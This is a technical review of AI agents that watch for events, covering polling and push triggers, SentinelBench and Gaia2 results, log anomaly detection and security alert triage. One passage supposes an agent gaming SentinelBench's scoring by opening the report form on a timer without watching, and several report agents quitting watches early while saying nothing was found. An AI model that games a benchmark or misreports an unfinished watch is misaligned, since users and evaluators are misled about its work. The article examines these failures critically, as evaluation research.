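The tool combines polling with event-driven monitoring. Ordinary code polls the page every second at almost no cost and wakes the model when the text changes. If the page changes twice in an hour, the code reads it about 3,600 times but the model reads it only two or three times. In SentinelBench, Maldaner and colleagues found that running GPT-5.4 on the typical task cost about five times as much with a tool that only let the agent sleep for a chosen time.

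If a page updates only when reloaded, the tool can take up to eight minutes to notice a new item. The tool becomes expensive when a page changes constantly. A live view counter, for example, would create a new block each time it changed, so the tool would call the model about once a minute. Because calls are limited, the tool can also miss brief events. If a share price dips for 30 seconds while the tool is waiting to call the model again, the dip never reaches the model, even though the code reads the page every second.

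Discarding blocks the model has already judged saves money but lets some errors persist. If the model wrongly rejects a new job listing, it will not see the listing again until the time limit. The tool can also miss a repeated event. Suppose the user wants to know when a server goes down for the second time. The first time the page changes from "up" to "down", the model correctly answers "no". When the same change happens again, the tool discards it as already judged.

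The tool can also miss changes that happen between calls. Each call saves a new baseline, so if a listing appears while the agent is handling an earlier one, it becomes part of the next baseline and the tool doesn't report it, though the agent may notice it in a screenshot. Operating systems have a similar problem, called a lost wakeup, in which an event occurs after a program checks for it but before the program starts to wait. Hunt and colleagues address this by comparing each new request to wait with both past and later events.

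The agent must also choose a condition that the tool can check. In the Kubernetes task, an agent that waits for "a new job that mentions Kubernetes" could miss the right listing, because the tool reads only the open page. The agent should wait for any new job and then open the listing.

### Scripts that wake the agent

Claude Code's Monitor tool uses a similar approach for logs and running programs. Claude writes a small script, and the harness runs it in the background and sends each printed line to Claude as a message. For example, a script that watches a server's log could print only the lines that contain an error code. Watching uses no model calls while the script prints nothing.

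The script may still poll. For example, it could check a server once a minute to see whether a software test has finished, and print a line only when the status changes. Some servers instead offer a WebSocket, a connection that lets them send messages at any time. Claude can listen to one directly, and each text message counts as an event. Anthropic notes that the watch ends if the server closes the connection or sends a message larger than one mebibyte (about a million bytes).

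With this design, the agent has to decide what counts as a possible event before it happens. If the script searches for "ERROR" and the program writes "FATAL", the agent receives nothing. If the script prints every line of a busy log, the agent has to read all of it, and each line adds to the history the model rereads later.

An agent can also read the log itself as the program writes it. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tested this on 34 tasks that involved faults such as memory leaks. The agent received the log in pieces covering up to one second or 1,024 characters, even while it was reasoning. It found faults about as accurately as agents that alternated between reading and reasoning, and considerably faster. But the model has to read the whole log, so this approach is better for briefly watching a program that logs little than for monitoring a busy service.

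### Push triggers

With a push trigger, the source notifies the monitor when something happens. A common form is the webhook, in which a service sends a message to a web address chosen by the developer whenever a certain kind of event occurs. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* describes how test results, chat messages and alerts can reach Claude Code this way while the user is away. The delay is usually short, and the monitor uses almost no resources during quiet periods.

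Gmail is a typical example. According to Google's *Push Notifications*, an application registers to watch a mailbox and receives a starting number for the mailbox's history. When the mailbox changes, Gmail sends a notification containing a newer number but not the email. The application then requests all changes since the last number it processed.

Most notifications arrive within a few seconds, but Google warns that some may be late or never arrive. Gmail also drops notifications for a mailbox when they exceed one per second. When the next notification arrives, the application can use the history numbers to find everything it missed. An application that reacted only to the content of each notification would never learn of events whose notifications didn't arrive.

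If no further notification comes, however, the application will not learn of the missed change. Google therefore recommends checking the history from time to time when no notifications have arrived for a while. If 1% of notifications were lost, the rest arrived in three seconds, and the application also polled once an hour, the average delay would be about 21 seconds. The hourly polling would add 24 checks a day, whereas polling alone would need more than 2,000 to achieve the same average delay. The hourly check also finds changes when the trigger has stopped working altogether.

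Many sources offer no suitable trigger. A job site may send an email about new listings but not about a changed requirement in an old one. Similarly, the simulated smartphone in Froger and colleagues' Gaia2 sends notifications only for the kinds of events on a list, which ranges from a few kinds to all of them depending on the setting. An agent can find other events only by opening the relevant app.

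A trigger also cannot speed up the response if the agent is too busy to receive it. In Claude Code, a scheduled check that comes due while Claude is working waits until Claude finishes its turn. If the same check comes due several times in that period, Anthropic says Claude Code runs it only once.

*Engagement Process* (2026) studied this problem with an assistant that had to answer urgent emails while working on a long task. Checking the inbox at fixed intervals during the task helped, but the assistant could still respond only when a check came due. An alternative interface showed new emails as they arrived and let the assistant interrupt its work, postpone the email or carry on.

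### Filtering before the model looks

Page comparisons, scripts and push triggers can all serve as the first stage of a two-stage detector. This stage uses little compute and wakes the model only when its condition is met, and the model then checks whether the event has occurred. Companies already use this design. Anthropic's *Watch monitors and alerts*, for example, describes an agent that investigates alerts from services such as Datadog, which send them when a measurement crosses a set limit.

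The overall hit rate is the filter's hit rate multiplied by the model's hit rate on the events that pass the filter. If the filter passes 90% of events and the model recognises 95% of those, the monitor detects 85.5%. A better model could raise this to 90% at most, because it does not receive the events that the filter drops.

In return, the filter can greatly reduce costs. The monitor from the previous section checks once a minute and faces one event a day. If a filter passes 1% of event-free checks to the model, the model makes about 15 judgments a day instead of 1,440. At $0.02 each, this lowers the daily cost from $28.80 to about $0.31.

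The effect on false alarms depends on whether the filter and the model make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one every 70 days, and precision rises from 40% to 98%. But a keyword filter may pass the pages most likely to mislead the model. If it passes every page that would mislead the model, the monitor raises as many false alarms as before and detects fewer events, so precision falls to 37%.

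The filter should usually call the model on very little evidence, because a needless call is cheap. Suppose a needless call costs $0.02, missing the event costs $50, and the event occurs once in 1,440 checks. The threshold formula from the previous section then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.58, so the filter should call the model even when the evidence is somewhat more probable without the event than with it. Passing every change in the page's text comes close to meeting this threshold, but a filter that requires an exact phrase may be far too strict.

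Hunt and colleagues tested how much the choice of filter matters. In their system, agents describe what they are waiting for in ordinary language, and a filter compares each finished job with these descriptions to decide which agent to wake. In 250 simulated cases, the filter should have woken a waiting agent, though the description and the event were often worded differently. A keyword filter missed 52.8% of these cases, while a small language model missed 3.6%. In 50 further cases where the filter should not have woken any agent, the keyword filter did so three times and the language model never did. The test was fairly easy, with at most seven waiting tasks to choose from.

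If the second stage recognised 95% of the events it received, the whole monitor would detect about 45% of events with the keyword filter and 92% with the language model. But in the simulation of a remote job, the system with a language model as its filter used about 920 tokens per wait, compared with about 205 for the script. When a job has a fixed identifier that the script can match exactly, the extra tokens don't improve detection.

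The developer can catch some of the events that the filter drops by having the model read the whole source a few times a day, whether or not the filter has passed anything. Four such checks would cost $0.08 a day in the earlier example, but they would mainly catch events that last long enough to be visible when a check runs.

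## How well web agents wait for an event

In published tests, web agents often catch a lasting event that happens within a few minutes, but they do worse when the wait is longer or the response has a deadline. The newest study, *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 combinations of model and harness on the time-sensitive tasks in Gaia2, the simulated smartphone, and the best combination passed 34.4%. In SentinelBench, where the main difficulty is waiting, the best agent passed 75 of the 100 tasks. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks from ten minutes to forty, the same agent passed 69.

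### How SentinelBench scores a watch

SentinelBench has 100 tasks, ten on each of ten imitation websites, which include an email service, a calendar, a stock-trading site and a music service. In the 38 "passive" tasks, the agent only has to notice and report an event, while the 42 "active" tasks also require it to take an action. In the other 20, the event never happens.

An agent passes a passive task if it opens the contact form at any time after the event. Opening the form ends the run. The agent passes an active task if the site's database is in the right state at the end, and a task without an event if it never opens the form. The harness stops any agent still working thirty seconds after the script of events ends.

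An agent could pass many passive tasks under these rules without looking at the page. Because the event times are spread evenly, an agent that always opened the form after five minutes would pass about half of them. One that always opened it after nine and a half minutes would pass about 95%, though its reaction times would be very long. Both agents would fail all 20 tasks without an event, which Maldaner and colleagues included partly to catch this strategy. An agent that never opened the form would pass those 20 and fail every passive task. A high score on either kind of task therefore means little without the other score, as with hit rates and false-alarm rates.

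The form ends the run, so an agent cannot send the user a progress report and keep watching. In ordinary use, telling the user that nothing has happened yet would be harmless if the agent kept watching. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues explain in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* that the harness tells the agent to open the form "once the necessary conditions are met and/or sufficient actions are taken". An agent that has checked a page twenty times could take "sufficient actions" as permission to stop.

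### Results for ten-minute tasks

Maldaner and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, set to do little reasoning before each step; GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model; and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model they ran on their own hardware. Each model controlled two versions of the same browser agent. One had a sleep tool, which pauses the agent for as many seconds as the agent chooses. The other had wait_for, which calls the model only when the page changes.

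The table shows how many tasks of each kind the agents passed. Reaction time covers only passed tasks that had an event.

| Model and tool | No event (of 20) | Passive (of 38) | Active (of 42) | All (of 100) | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 19 | 35 | 21 | 75 | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 14 | 29 | 25 | 68 | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
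| GPT-4o, wait_for | 19 | 24 | 5 | 48 | $0.13 | 22.8 s |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 20 | 20 | 6 | 46 | $0.29 | 48.6 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait_for | 19 | 19 | 10 | 48 | $0.01 | 60.1 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 19 | 15 | 15 | 49 | $0.02 | 123.8 s |

The total scores overstate how well the weaker models do, because an agent that does nothing gets 20 points. On the 80 tasks with an event, GPT-4o passed 26 with sleep and 29 with wait_for, while GPT-5.4 passed 54 with sleep and 56 with wait_for.

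Most of GPT-5.4's seven-point gain from wait_for therefore came from the tasks without an event. It wrongly ended one of these 20 watches (5%) with wait_for and six (30%) with sleep. The benchmark scores all of these as false reports, but in some the agent stopped early and said it had found nothing, as it did when watching for a mention by Diana Miller. With only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate with sleep is about 12% to 54%, and a gap this large between the tools would arise by chance about 9% of the time if they were equally reliable.

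Early stops may also explain much of the gap on passive tasks. The agent with sleep failed nine of the 38 passive tasks. If it was as likely to quit during a passive task as during a task without an event, and equally likely to quit at any moment, it would have quit before the event in about 15% of the 38, or roughly six. On this estimate, the agent usually recognised the event if it was still watching when the event happened.

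### Why active tasks reverse the result

All three models passed fewer active tasks with wait_for than with sleep. GPT-5.4 passed 21, compared with 25 with sleep, and the three models together passed 36 of 126, compared with 46. On passive tasks they did better with wait_for, passing 78 of 114, compared with 64. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

Still, the pattern fits how the tools work. In one active task, the user expects a calendar invitation that mentions a trip to Hawaii only in its description. Since wait_for reads only the open page, an agent that uses it to look for an invitation about Hawaii may keep waiting after the invitation arrives. An agent with sleep gets a new screenshot after each pause and has another chance to open the invitation. Maldaner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by telling the agent to wait for any new invitation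 and then read it.

The models also differed on relative conditions, such as "tell me when 4 more issues get filed". With wait_for, GPT-4o passed 50% of the tasks with absolute conditions and 23% of those with relative ones. Qwen also did worse on relative conditions with both tools. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on them, passing 77% of the relative tasks and 64% of the absolute ones with wait_for. This may be partly because slightly more of the absolute tasks were active, and active tasks were harder. Still, GPT-5.4 does not seem to have had serious trouble remembering a number for ten minutes.

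### Cost and reaction time

The agents with `sleep` could choose how long to pause but chose badly. The logs show they slept for only five to ten seconds at a time or not at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with `sleep` and six with `wait_for`.

At the median cost of $1.17, each of those 19.5 calls cost about six cents, and the agent made one roughly every 20 seconds. With one event in ten minutes, checking that often is optimal under the polling interval formula only if each minute of delay costs the user about $10. Few users would pay that much to learn a minute sooner about a new song or a job listing.

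Frequent checks did not make the agent very fast either. An agent that polled every ten seconds and responded at once would react after five seconds on average, but GPT-5.4's median reaction time with sleep was 42.3 seconds. Most of the delay probably came from reading the screenshot, carrying out any action the task required, and opening the form. Its median with wait_for was 9.4 seconds longer, but the other two models were about twice as fast with wait_for as with sleep.

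Reaction times are harder to compare between models because they depend on the hardware each model runs on. Qwen was slow partly because Maldaner and colleagues ran it on their own hardware, which generated text more slowly than OpenAI's service. The reaction times also exclude all failures, so an agent that responds quickly to easy events but misses difficult ones can have a low median.

### Longer waits

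To test longer waits, Maldaner and colleagues replayed the same events at a quarter of the speed, so a task could last up to 40 minutes. They ran only GPT-5.4 on these slower tasks.

| Measure | wait_for, 10 min | wait_for, 40 min | sleep, 10 min | sleep, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed (of 100) | 75 | 69 | 68 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $0.48 | $1.17 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 54.8 s | 42.3 s | 38.9 s |

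The agent with `sleep` now cost almost ten times as much as the agent with `wait_for` and passed 13 fewer tasks. Most of its failures were early stops. The agent with `wait_for`, however, was slightly more likely to miss an event and still be waiting when the run ended. A user could notice an early stop if the agent sends a message when it quits, but a missed event is harder to notice because the user gets no message.

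With sleep, successful tasks cost steadily more the later the event came, and the most expensive task cost $31.15. With wait_for, the cost depended little on when the event came, although a few tasks cost much more than the rest, up to $10.59. When the tasks became four times as long, the median cost with sleep rose about fourfold. If the agent had kept its whole history, checked just as often and always waited for the event, rereading that history would have cost about sixteen times as much. The agent probably avoided this larger increase partly by quitting early.

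Success fell with both tools, but that alone doesn't show that detection gets worse during a watch, because a longer task also gives the agent more time to quit. The slower playback also added no events for the agents to judge, so the 40-minute tasks mainly tested whether an agent could stay idle for longer. A real inbox receives about four times as many messages in 40 minutes as in ten, and each irrelevant message is another chance for a false alarm.

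In October 2025, Microsoft Research had published results for even longer waits, using an early version of SentinelBench with 28 scenarios. SentinelStep, which resets the agent after each check, made little difference on tasks lasting 30 seconds or one minute. It raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks.

Microsoft Research does not state how many runs these percentages represent. The smallest number that fits all three is 18. In that case, the agent passed one run at each length without SentinelStep, and with it passed six at one hour and seven at two hours. With so few runs, the improvement at one hour could be due to chance, and the two-hour score with SentinelStep would be only one success higher than the one-hour score. SentinelStep probably does help, since scores rose at both lengths and the agent had an obvious problem with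 its context filling up. But even with SentinelStep, the agent failed about two thirds of the hour-long tasks.

### Tasks with deadlines

Gaia2's Time tasks add a deadline to the wait. In one, the user asks the agent to message several colleagues about who will order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. To pass, the agent has to take every required action within its time window, and the time it spends thinking counts as elapsed time.

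When Froger and colleagues first tested models on Gaia2's Time tasks, no model passed more than 8.5% of them. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score on Gaia2 but failed every Time task. More reasoning improved GPT-5's scores on Execution tasks, which require a series of actions in the right order, but lowered its scores on Time tasks.

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Execution tasks passed | Time tasks passed |
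|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then reran the Time tasks without counting the time the model spent generating text. GPT-5's score at the high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. So in about a third of the tasks, GPT-5 could work out what to do but took too long to do it.

Slowness does not explain the failures on the other two thirds of the tasks. Some of those tasks were probably difficult for reasons unrelated to time, since GPT-5 also failed about 31% of the Execution tasks. Others required several actions within a narrow window, which was hard for an agent limited to one tool call at a time. If the Execution score is a rough upper limit on what GPT-5 could have achieved, slowness accounts for about half of the gap between that limit and its score of zero.

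The newer results from Jung and colleagues are higher, but they varied widely by harness. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 29.4% of the 160 Time tasks in a harness called Hermes, 28.1% in Claude Code and 13.8% in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 passed between 9.4% and 13.8%. Like the original runs, these counted thinking time, so the scores partly depend on the speed of the harness and of the service that ran the model.

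The scores of 8.5% and 34.4% are hard to compare because Jung and colleagues also changed the grading, so the rise does not show that the models improved fourfold. Under the original rules, the agent was graded when it first sent the user a message, and the run ended if it had not yet done everything required. When Jung and colleagues applied these rules to Hermes, it failed every Time run because it sent a progress message before it had finished. They instead let each run continue until the agent had responded to the last event, and then graded the whole run. This seems fairer to an agent that keeps its user informed.

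Researchers also disagree about whether thinking time should count. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated organisation, objects that Gaia2's clock ties a model's score to how a provider serves it. The same model could fail on a busy server and pass on a fast one. CoworkerBench instead advances its clock by a fixed time for each action the agent takes. This makes comparisons between models more reproducible, but real time is better for deciding whether to trust a particular service with a deadline, because a slow server affects a user who needs a cab in three minutes just as much as a slow model does.

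The Time tasks test how an agent reacts to events more than how it watches for them. In one run that Jung and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 invited four people to a film night and then finished its turn. The harness moved the simulated clock forward to the first reply and sent the agent a notification. The agent booked a cab for that person 17.5 seconds after the reply, and added the film night to the calendar 12.9 seconds after the last reply. It met both deadlines, but it never had to decide when to check for replies. An agent that performs well with notifications could still stop waiting too early on an ordinary web page.

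### Events that disappear

Nearly all of SentinelBench's events last until the end of the run. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested agents on events that end sooner. In one of their five tasks, the agent has to click a notification that disappears after four seconds. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B found the right target in all 100 trials when the screen stayed still while it was thinking. When the screen kept running, the agent failed all 100 trials because its response took 5.3 seconds.

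Agents can also fail even when they respond in time. In another task, a balloon drifted across the screen, and the agent clicked where the balloon had been when it started thinking. Chen and Wang kept the timing of the click the same but updated its position from the latest screenshot. At speeds between 4 and 16 pixels per second, this raised success from 0% to 100%. In a third task, a trading signal reversed after two seconds, so the agent's choice to buy or sell was wrong by the time it acted. Updating the click's position cannot correct that error, because the agent has to make the decision again.

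Starting again with a newer screenshot can fail if the screen changes once more during the second attempt. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the agent hit it every time with its original click but missed every time if it restarted. Restarting worked well when something changed only once. For example, after a login code changed, the agent entered the new one correctly in 98% of trials.

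Chen and Wang built a faster controller that keeps taking screenshots while the model thinks and corrects the pending action just before carrying it out. With the same 27-billion-parameter model and an eight-second deadline, it succeeded in every trial, while the existing controller Agent S3 always failed. With a one-second deadline, neither succeeded. The corrections were specific to each task, so the method will not work on an arbitrary website without further development.

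These tasks last only seconds, but they show what a monitor needs to do once a brief event begins. In SentinelBench, half of GPT-5.4's successful responses with wait_for took longer than 51.7 seconds. An agent that slow could usually act during a five-minute dip in a share price, but it would often be too late for a one-minute dip. Before buying, it should also check that the price is still low. If the user only wants to know that the dip happened, a delay of a minute may not matter, provided the monitor saw the low price.

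### Knowing how long to wait

A language model has no clock, so it can tell how long it has been watching only if the harness includes the time in its context or gives it a tool that reads a clock. The harnesses that Jung and colleagues tested showed the model the simulated date and let it look up the time with a command. Garikaparthi's *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) studies how models estimate durations, but SentinelBench does not measure how long its agents believed they had been waiting.

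An agent with sleep could estimate elapsed time by adding up its pauses, but the total would leave out the time it spent thinking. Twenty ten-second pauses add up to 200 seconds, even if the run has lasted nearly seven minutes. Underestimating the time this way should make an agent wait too long, but GPT-5.4 with sleep more often stopped too soon.

The number of unsuccessful checks may therefore matter more than the elapsed time. Microsoft Research observed that agents tend to give up after a few attempts, and an agent with sleep makes many more attempts than one with wait_for. To test this, an experimenter could vary the number of checks while keeping the total wait the same, and show the agent the elapsed time in only half of the runs. If agents stopped after a certain number of checks whether or not they could see the time, a clock would not solve the problem, but a tool that checks without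 calling the model would.

In other tasks, the agent has to judge when to act from what a person is doing. Maldaner and colleagues compare SentinelBench with Pare-Bench (Nathani and colleagues, 2026), a set of 143 scenarios in four kinds of application. In each scenario, an assistant watches a simulated user and must decide when to step in. It receives events as notifications, so it does not have to find them on a page. The timing is hard to judge because the user has not stated a condition such as "100 likes". If the assistant offers help too early, it interrupts the user for no reason, and if it waits too long, the help is no longer useful.

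### How close the tests come to real use

SentinelBench's tasks are easier than many real requests in some ways. The instructions often tell the agent where to look. For example, the user who expects an invitation about Hawaii says the agent will need to open each event to check. Most conditions are also objective, such as a number of stars or a particular word. Maldaner and colleagues leave vaguer requests, such as reporting any urgent bugs, to future work.

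Several of the tasks without an event are unlikely to cause false alarms. In one, the agent must wait until a software project has 100,000 stars, although the target in another task on the same site is 2,000. An agent waiting for 50 job listings or 100 calendar events in a month also has little reason to think that the condition has been met. A harder test would include near misses, such as a job listing that mentions Kubernetes only to say that it is not required.

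The timing of events is artificial too. Target events occur at random times, and a language model chose the times of the others. Real sources often have patterns that a good monitor could use to decide when to check, such as an inbox that is busy on weekday mornings. SentinelBench cannot show whether an agent would learn such patterns, or what happens when an event is days away.

The runs are also too short to show how errors accumulate over longer watches. If GPT-5.4 with wait_for had an independent 5% risk of wrongly ending the watch every ten minutes, it would have a 74% chance of lasting an hour but less than a 0.1% chance of lasting a day. If the risk instead depends mostly on the task, an agent that handles the first hour correctly would usually handle the rest.

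Models stronger than GPT-5.4 are now available, so a current agent would probably score higher than 75. Maldaner and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting. More reasoning might help the agent recognise difficult events or avoid finishing too early, but the Gaia2 results suggest that it would also slow the agent down. It could still raise the overall SentinelBench score, because most of the benchmark's events stay available until the agent responds.

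SentinelBench has no human baseline. Maldaner and colleagues attempted most of the tasks themselves to check that they were possible, but do not report how often they succeeded or how quickly they reacted. Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator could solve every task in Gaia2 but took longer than any of the models, partly because of the interface the annotators had to use.

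## Watching logs and system alerts

Running programs add lines such as "Payment 8841 took 212 ms" or "Connection to 10.0.0.7 failed" to a busy log stream many times a second, while a web page may stay the same for hours. The difficulty for an agent watching the log is finding the few lines that matter among millions.

A service that writes 1,000 lines a second, at 30 tokens a line, produces about 2.6 billion tokens a day, enough to fill a million-token context window every 33 seconds. At $3 per million tokens, reading every line once would cost about $7,800 a day. Reading the logs of smaller systems is expensive too. HDFS, a public log collection described in *Try with Simpler* (2023), contains 11.2 million messages logged over 38.7 hours, or about 80 a second. At 30 tokens a line, reading them would cost about $620 a day for about 208 million tokens.

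### From log lines to an alert

Operators therefore let cheaper programs decide which lines a language model reads. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, describes the usual early steps as parsing, aggregation and scoring. With a language model added at the end, the pipeline works as follows:

1. A parser replaces the variable parts of each line with placeholders. "Connection to 10.0.0.7 failed" and "Connection to 10.0.0.9 failed" both become the template "Connection to ADDRESS failed".
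2. A program groups the lines into windows, for example by user session or by every 100 lines, and counts how often each template occurs in each window.
3. A detector compares these counts, or the order of the templates, with earlier windows and gives each new window a score.
4. Windows with unusual scores go to the language model, along with the original lines.
5. The model can request more data, such as another server's log or the processor load at the time.
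6. The model raises an alert or dismisses the window.

This two-stage detector makes monitoring much less expensive. At 1,000 lines a second, a log produces 864,000 hundred-line windows a day. If the first stage passes one window in a thousand to the model, the model reads about 2.6 million tokens a day, which costs about $8. But if nearly all of those 864 windows are harmless, the model still has to dismiss all but one of the harmless ones to keep false alarms to one a day.

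Mistakes in the early steps affect everything that follows. If a parser treats a status code as a variable, "Request finished with status 200" and "Request finished with status 500" become the same template, and the counts no longer show that requests are failing. The survey recommends using language models to interpret logs alongside conventional detectors. It also warns that a model's summary is unsafe to act on if the operator can't trace it to particular log lines and times.

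### Why high scores on older public logs mean little

Researchers have long tested log detectors on the same few public datasets, including HDFS and BGL. HDFS comes from a file system that stores large files in blocks across many machines, and its messages are grouped into sessions, one for each block. BGL comes from Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022), BGL contains 4.7 million messages, 7.34% of them labeled as anomalies.

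Detectors often get nearly perfect scores on both, but *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this success comes from repetition in the data. The 575,061 HDFS sessions contain only 589 different sets of template counts. When Xiao and colleagues randomly split the sessions into training and test data, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same counts as a training session. A detector could therefore do well by remembering which sets of counts had been anomalous.

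They then made the tests harder. For HDFS, they put all sessions with the same counts in either the training or the test set, so no pattern appeared in both. For BGL, they trained the detectors on the first 70% of the log and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average precision of four detectors, meaning precision averaged over all possible alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that ranks windows at random scores about the base rate.

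| Detector | HDFS, random split | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random split | BGL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Template counts, decision trees | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Template order, neural network | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Words in templates, decision trees | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

The results for the later BGL period are the most relevant to a monitor, because a monitor learns from past logs and is then used on later ones. The detectors had seen 1,524 templates when testing began, and another 1,222 appeared afterward. More than half of the anomalous windows contained at least one new template. A detector that only counts known templates cannot tell a new error message from a new routine message, but one that uses the words in the message might. The word-based detector did best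 in this test, although the simpler count-based one beat it when Xiao and colleagues moved the test to an earlier period.

None of these detectors was a large language model or watched a log continuously. Xiao and colleagues scored complete HDFS sessions and BGL windows of exactly 100 lines. A detector scoring a complete session can use information about how it ended, but a live monitor may have to raise an alarm while the session is still in progress.

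### Language models as detectors

A language model can interpret an error message it has never seen, but without outside knowledge of the system it tends to raise false alarms. In *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, smaller models labelled nearly every event anomalous, and the problem was less severe in the larger Mistral-7B. *R-Log* (2025) found both false alarms and missed anomalies. A general Qwen model labelled most logs abnormal, while SuperLog, a model specialised for logs, labelled most of them normal on one dataset.

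A detector that scores well on HDFS, where 2.9% of sessions are anomalous, would have lower precision on a source with rarer faults. Suppose its hit rate and precision on HDFS are both 90%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. With the same hit and false-alarm rates on the stream of 864,000 windows a day, ten of them anomalous, it would raise nine true alarms and about 2,600 false ones, so its precision would be 0.3%.

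Both studies scored models on labelled pieces of log rather than a continuous stream, so they don't show whether the models could keep up with one. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) criticises the field for concentrating on precision and hit rate, and also measures speed and resistance to noise. If a system writes 1,000 log lines a second, a new 100-line window arrives every tenth of a second. A model that takes two seconds per window would need 20 copies running in parallel.

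A model can also fail to give a usable answer. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), which compares three language models with conventional tools on security logs, counts an invalid response during an anomaly as a miss. This is the right choice for a monitor, because the operator receives no alert whether the model misjudges the log or makes a formatting error.

### Deciding which security alerts are real

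In security work, other programs usually do the first detection by applying fixed rules to logs and network traffic. They send alerts to a security team. In alert triage, the team dismisses each alert or escalates it for a closer look. *CORTEX* (2025) cites estimates that large organisations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. Estimates of the share of false alerts range from 40–45% in industry reports to nearly 99% in some academic studies.

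*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested language models on 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of a simulated company network. An attack had caused 225 of them. The agent received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding records before deciding. The paper compared five common ways of organising this work, all using OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1.

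The simplest method, in which the model made up to three searches before deciding, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. More elaborate methods used up to 6.6 times as many tokens and missed more attacks. Two of them had the model review its own decision. One review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while the other corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Many missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. An agent that could search, read the result and search again dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, but only 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong user or the wrong hour. When most alerts are harmless, an agent that treats empty results as evidence of safety will usually be right, so the mistake is easy to overlook in a test that reports only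 overall accuracy.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, and another runs the searches. A third challenges the proposed decision without seeing the reasoning behind it. The fourth makes the final decision and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts.

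The tradeoff was more false escalations. Judging by the published scores, the simplest method escalated one harmless alert and AIDA escalated twelve. The table shows how their precision would change if only 1% of alerts came from attacks.

| Method | Hit rate | Precision in the test (18% attack alerts) | Precision with 1% attack alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three searches, one decision | 59.6% | 99% | 86% |
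| AIDA | 96.9% | 95% | 45% |

With 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would escalate about 97 real alerts and 116 false ones, while the simplest method would escalate about 60 real alerts and 10 false ones. Analysts could probably handle 213 alerts more easily than 10,000, so AIDA may still be the better choice. The estimate for the simplest method is uncertain because it depends on a single false escalation.

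The test may also have been easier than real triage. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of attack alerts with no false escalations, doing better than AIDA on both measures. The agents did not know this pattern in advance, so their errors still show weaknesses in how they investigate. But on a real network, the same rules would also fire when a customer's browser sent a bad request, and AIDA's score doesn't show how well it would distinguish those alerts from attacks.

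An agent can also miss some alerts without missing the attack. All 225 alerts came from one campaign, and even the simplest method escalated 134 of them, so an analyst would probably have learned of the attack. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of operations agents, recommends measuring precision and hit rates for both single records and whole events. Measured by whole events, the agents would look better on the noisy scanning that caused most of the alerts. The test provides little evidence about quieter steps, because only two alerts came from the attacker gaining greater privileges.

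Other tests give higher scores. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one dataset and 34 of 35 in another. Across both, it recognised 52 of the 55 real alerts and accepted none of the 80 false ones. But Tsegai and colleagues point out that this benchmark supplies a selected recording of network traffic with each alert, so the agent does not have to search a larger collection of records for the evidence. Eighty false alerts are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as about 3.7%, and if 1% of alerts were real, precision could then be as low as 20%.

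Neither benchmark tested continuous monitoring. Tsegai and colleagues used four days of records, but the agents judged each alert separately, and the harness prompted them whenever there was something to judge.

### Detecting faults in running systems

Operations agents look after online services. They may have to detect a fault, find the component responsible, explain the cause and repair it. An agent can get a high overall score despite poor detection, so the detection results need to be read separately.

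*AIOpsLab* (2025) is a benchmark that introduces faults into small online services, such as a hotel booking site. In its detection tasks, the agent examines one episode and reports whether a fault is present. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 32 of these tasks, and the design of the agent mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 68.8% of the tasks right with the benchmark's standard agent. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini got 25.0% with that agent but 90.6% with AOI, a system that separates planning, reading data and making changes.

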